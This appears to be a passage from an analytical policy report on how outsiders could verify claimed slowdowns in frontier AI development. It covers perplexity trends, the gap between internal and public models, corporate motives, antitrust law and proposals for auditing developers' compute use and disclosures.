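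Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During that time, OpenAI was developing models that reason step by step, which made them far more capable without improving their perplexity. An assessor who tracked only perplexity might have concluded that OpenAI had paused. A developer could therefore respect a limit on perplexity and still make rapid progress through later stages of training.

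Shortages and costs, rather than pacing, explain much of the flat stretch. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pre-training run in line with its earlier growth would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a single run could have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for customers and experiments, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models.

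Pre-training scores began improving quickly again in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to AI doing the research. Its figures show the company speeding up in the same year its leaders endorsed a slowdown. This makes the figures more believable, as does their usefulness to competitors, though OpenAI chose which test to report.

Comparing scores between companies is harder. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison was possible only because Microsoft used the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data. No one knows the lowest possible score, either. As models approach it, their scores will improve more slowly even if each small gain makes them much more capable, and to an outsider this would look like pacing.

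### Measuring the gap between internal and public models

A developer's internal models show more directly whether its research has slowed. To measure their lead, an assessor gives the best internal model and the best public one the same tests under the same conditions, then converts the difference in scores into time:

lead in months = 12 × difference in points ÷ points gained per year

Suppose the internal model is 5 points ahead. If scores rise by 15 points a year, that lead equals 4 months of progress. If they rise 1.9 times as fast, by 28.5 points a year, it equals 2.1 months.

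Converting the gap from points to months matters because faster research widens the gap in points even when the release policy stays the same. A developer that always releases its models three months after finishing them would have a gap of 3.75 points at the slower rate and about 7.1 at the faster one. Only a growing gap in months suggests that the developer is taking longer to release its models.

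| What the developer does | Internal scores | Public scores | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds releases and develops at full speed | Keep rising | Stop rising | Grows |
| Slows development and releases as before | Rise more slowly | Keep rising until they catch up | Shrinks, if measured at the old rate |
| Slows both equally | Rise more slowly | Rise more slowly | Changes little, if measured at the old rate |
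| Speeds up both | Rise faster | Rise faster | Changes little, if measured at the new rate |

A wide gap between the models a company has trained and those it has released is poor evidence of pacing, and often suggests the opposite. When METR reported on 5 November, Anthropic had three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. At least one run ended around or after the publication of Amodei's first essay, though a company can't be expected to redirect months of work in a few weeks. Customers who noticed only that these models were missing could have mistaken a delay in releases for a slowdown in research.

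Including newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from the 1.7 times given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anyone who plots only released models will tend to notice both accelerations and slowdowns late.

An older case shows how withholding a model can even speed up research. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for late 2024, then removed the date from its website. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Bloomberg reported that the schedule had slipped, while SemiAnalysis reported that training had succeeded and that Anthropic was using the model internally to generate data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its answers. If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic was already using the model to build its next one while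 customers waited.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that by November 2026 staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training them altogether. These are opposite outcomes for an assessor, because keeping models internal would widen the gap between internal and public models while development continued, whereas stopping training would end development. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

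Published results sometimes reveal part of the gap between a company's internal and released models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which shows an ability that outsiders could not test. But a company chooses which results to publish and may spend far more compute on one problem than any customer would, so such a result doesn't show how far ahead its internal models are on average.

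The index also has weaknesses. It measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned, according to Infobae, that it might exaggerate real improvement and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models for its own internal tests, which would raise their scores on those tests relative to Epoch AI's independent ones. If this raised the scores of internal and public models equally, the gap between them would not change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models do much worse on the messy work inside companies than benchmark-based forecasts predict. A lead of several months on tests may therefore be worth less in practice.

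### Other reasons to want a slowdown

A slowdown may be real and still serve purposes other than safety. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) believes that concern about safety motivates the call for pacing, but argues that pacing would also give the leading companies time to deal with several strategic problems that have built up because their models improved so quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A leading company has more to gain from an agreed slowdown than one that is behind, but slowing down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

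Anthropic might also have slowed development to improve its profit margins. Moving chips from training to customers could raise its revenue just as investors were examining the company. But postponing a training run saves little by itself, because Anthropic has already committed to pay for most of its chips. The pause in general releases also counts against this explanation, since models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

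The timing only partly fits a stock-market motive. Amodei's first essay came out while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, and some readers took it for marketing. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so by 30 November it no longer needed to impress buyers in the offering. In the registration statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic had also told them that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That makes it harder to argue that Anthropic sold its shares on the promise of a slowdown. But it also makes the date of the decision to postpone the run important, because Anthropic had planned the run for the same month as the listing.

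China's Global Times described the September proposal as a way to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and preserve American dominance, according to the newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's essays give this charge some support. In the first, he argued that the United States could join in coordinated pacing without losing its lead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he combined cooperation with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". Someone who wants to preserve a lead may prefer a slowdown that binds both sides while chip controls remain. That motive explains the design of the international proposal better than it explains Anthropic's own delay, which would narrow the American lead if it had any effect on it.

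An assessor can partly tell whether the motive is safety or profit by checking where the freed staff and chips go. If the motive is safety, they should go to safety and security work, and the training run should start when that work meets a stated condition. If it is profit, most of the chips should go to serving customers. Anthropic's staff transfers fit the safety explanation, but the company has not published where the chips went.

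### Choice, agreement and shortage under antitrust law

Whether companies slow development alone or together has legal consequences. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the chief executives' public statements of 12 September formed an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

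Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides alone to delay training a model has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Section 2 covers a single company's conduct, but only if it uses improper means to gain or keep a monopoly, or comes dangerously close to gaining one that way. A developer that trains later because its chips have not arrived has not restrained trade, though it may have broken a contract or misled its customers about what it could supply.

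The same six-week delay could therefore be lawful if Anthropic chose it alone, illegal if rivals agreed on it, and outside the scope of antitrust law if late chips caused it. Plaintiffs need evidence of an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Public endorsements on the same day go beyond similar behaviour, but none of the four companies named a limit, a date or a model it would delay.

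Amodei wrote that the government should issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The defendants can argue that he was asking for permission before any agreement existed. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. The plaintiffs can argue that this shows he was willing to go ahead without an exemption, though Altman may have meant only the evaluators and safety standards.

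A sincere concern for safety would matter a great deal in judging whether a company withheld a model, but it may not protect an agreement in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could refuse to compete on price because competition would endanger the public. METR's findings may be more useful to the defence, because private plaintiffs have to show that a violation injured them, and in October Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as in the past.

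The lawsuit also gives all four companies a legal reason to describe any delay as their own decision, so their statements deserve less weight. Amodei called Anthropic's November steps "voluntary and unilateral", which may well be accurate, but a company with that legal motive would probably use those words even if they were false. Meeting notes and messages between rivals would be better evidence.

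### Auditing how developers use their compute

Outsiders could check a claimed slowdown more easily if they knew how a company used its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers regularly publish this information and let an independent auditor verify it. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which chips it used and for how long. It would then classify each job by whether it helped improve capabilities, convert the use of different chips into H100-equivalents, and publish each category's share of the total. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research.

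| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The published shares add up to slightly less than 100 percent because Larsen and Dean separately count the compute used for customer requests that also feed into training, which is about 2 percent of the company's total at first. The first set of shares is realistic, since it resembles Anthropic's spending in early 2026. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

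An auditor could start by checking whether a company's logs account for all its chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 65 million hours of work and 4 million of idle time, 3 million are missing. That is only about 4 percent of the total, but more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Because a small discrepancy could conceal a substantial training run, the auditor would need to compare the logs with cloud bills, electricity records and lists of installed chips.

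The classification of computing jobs is easier to manipulate. Generating practice problems for a safety test may also produce good training data, and a tool that helps engineers find security flaws may help them write better training code. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but admit that many cases are borderline. An auditor could select jobs at random, read the code and transcripts, and check whether the results were later used in a training run. Chips reported as idle need the same scrutiny, because a company could reserve them for a postponed run and call them spare. The company might also rent chips through a partner whose logs the auditor never sees.

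Shares can also mislead when the total is growing. Reducing capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent cuts it by about 70 percent at first. If the company's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, the amount of compute for capabilities research returns to its old level after about 15 months:

ln(64 ÷ 19) ÷ ln(2.6) = about 1.27 years

An honest disclosure would therefore give amounts of compute as well as shares, though even the amounts would not show improvements in efficiency. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a fixed amount of compute could still produce faster progress if researchers or their models found better methods.

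In the example, the company serves customers with 2.7 times as much compute as before, so the reallocation could also earn a developer with unmet demand more money in the short run. An assessor who sees capabilities research shrink should check how much of the freed compute went to safety.

### What developers have to disclose about internal models

Current laws require some reporting, but very little of it would help outsiders judge a slowdown. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see the summaries. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training compute. Officials may therefore know about a planned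 run before it starts, but the law does not require the developer to publish its schedule or explain a postponement.

Voluntary reports have been unreliable about the speed of development. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In August Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR later compared the public and private versions of the August report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic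 estimated how much AI speeds up research and METR estimated growth in test scores. But the outside reviewers found a problem that readers of the public report could not have found.

Researchers mostly ask for numbers they can follow over time. Ajeya Cotra of METR has called on other developers to publish their models' perplexity, and Mowshowitz thinks each company's trend would be useful even if outsiders could not compare companies. Anthropic's silence is only weak evidence that it has something to hide, because securities rules restrict what it can say until 14 December. Regular reports on internal deployment would also show whether a developer had paused a model's release while using it more heavily for its own research.

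Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. UA.News reports that his proposals also include public reports of serious incidents and audits by government agencies or licensed organisations. The risk assessments would leave dated records of what a company intended to train and when its own staff could use the result. A developer could provide part of this record voluntarily by giving its training schedule to an auditor every quarter. If the developer then announced a delay, the auditor could confirm the original start date and whether the chips were ready by then, without publishing the rest of the plan.
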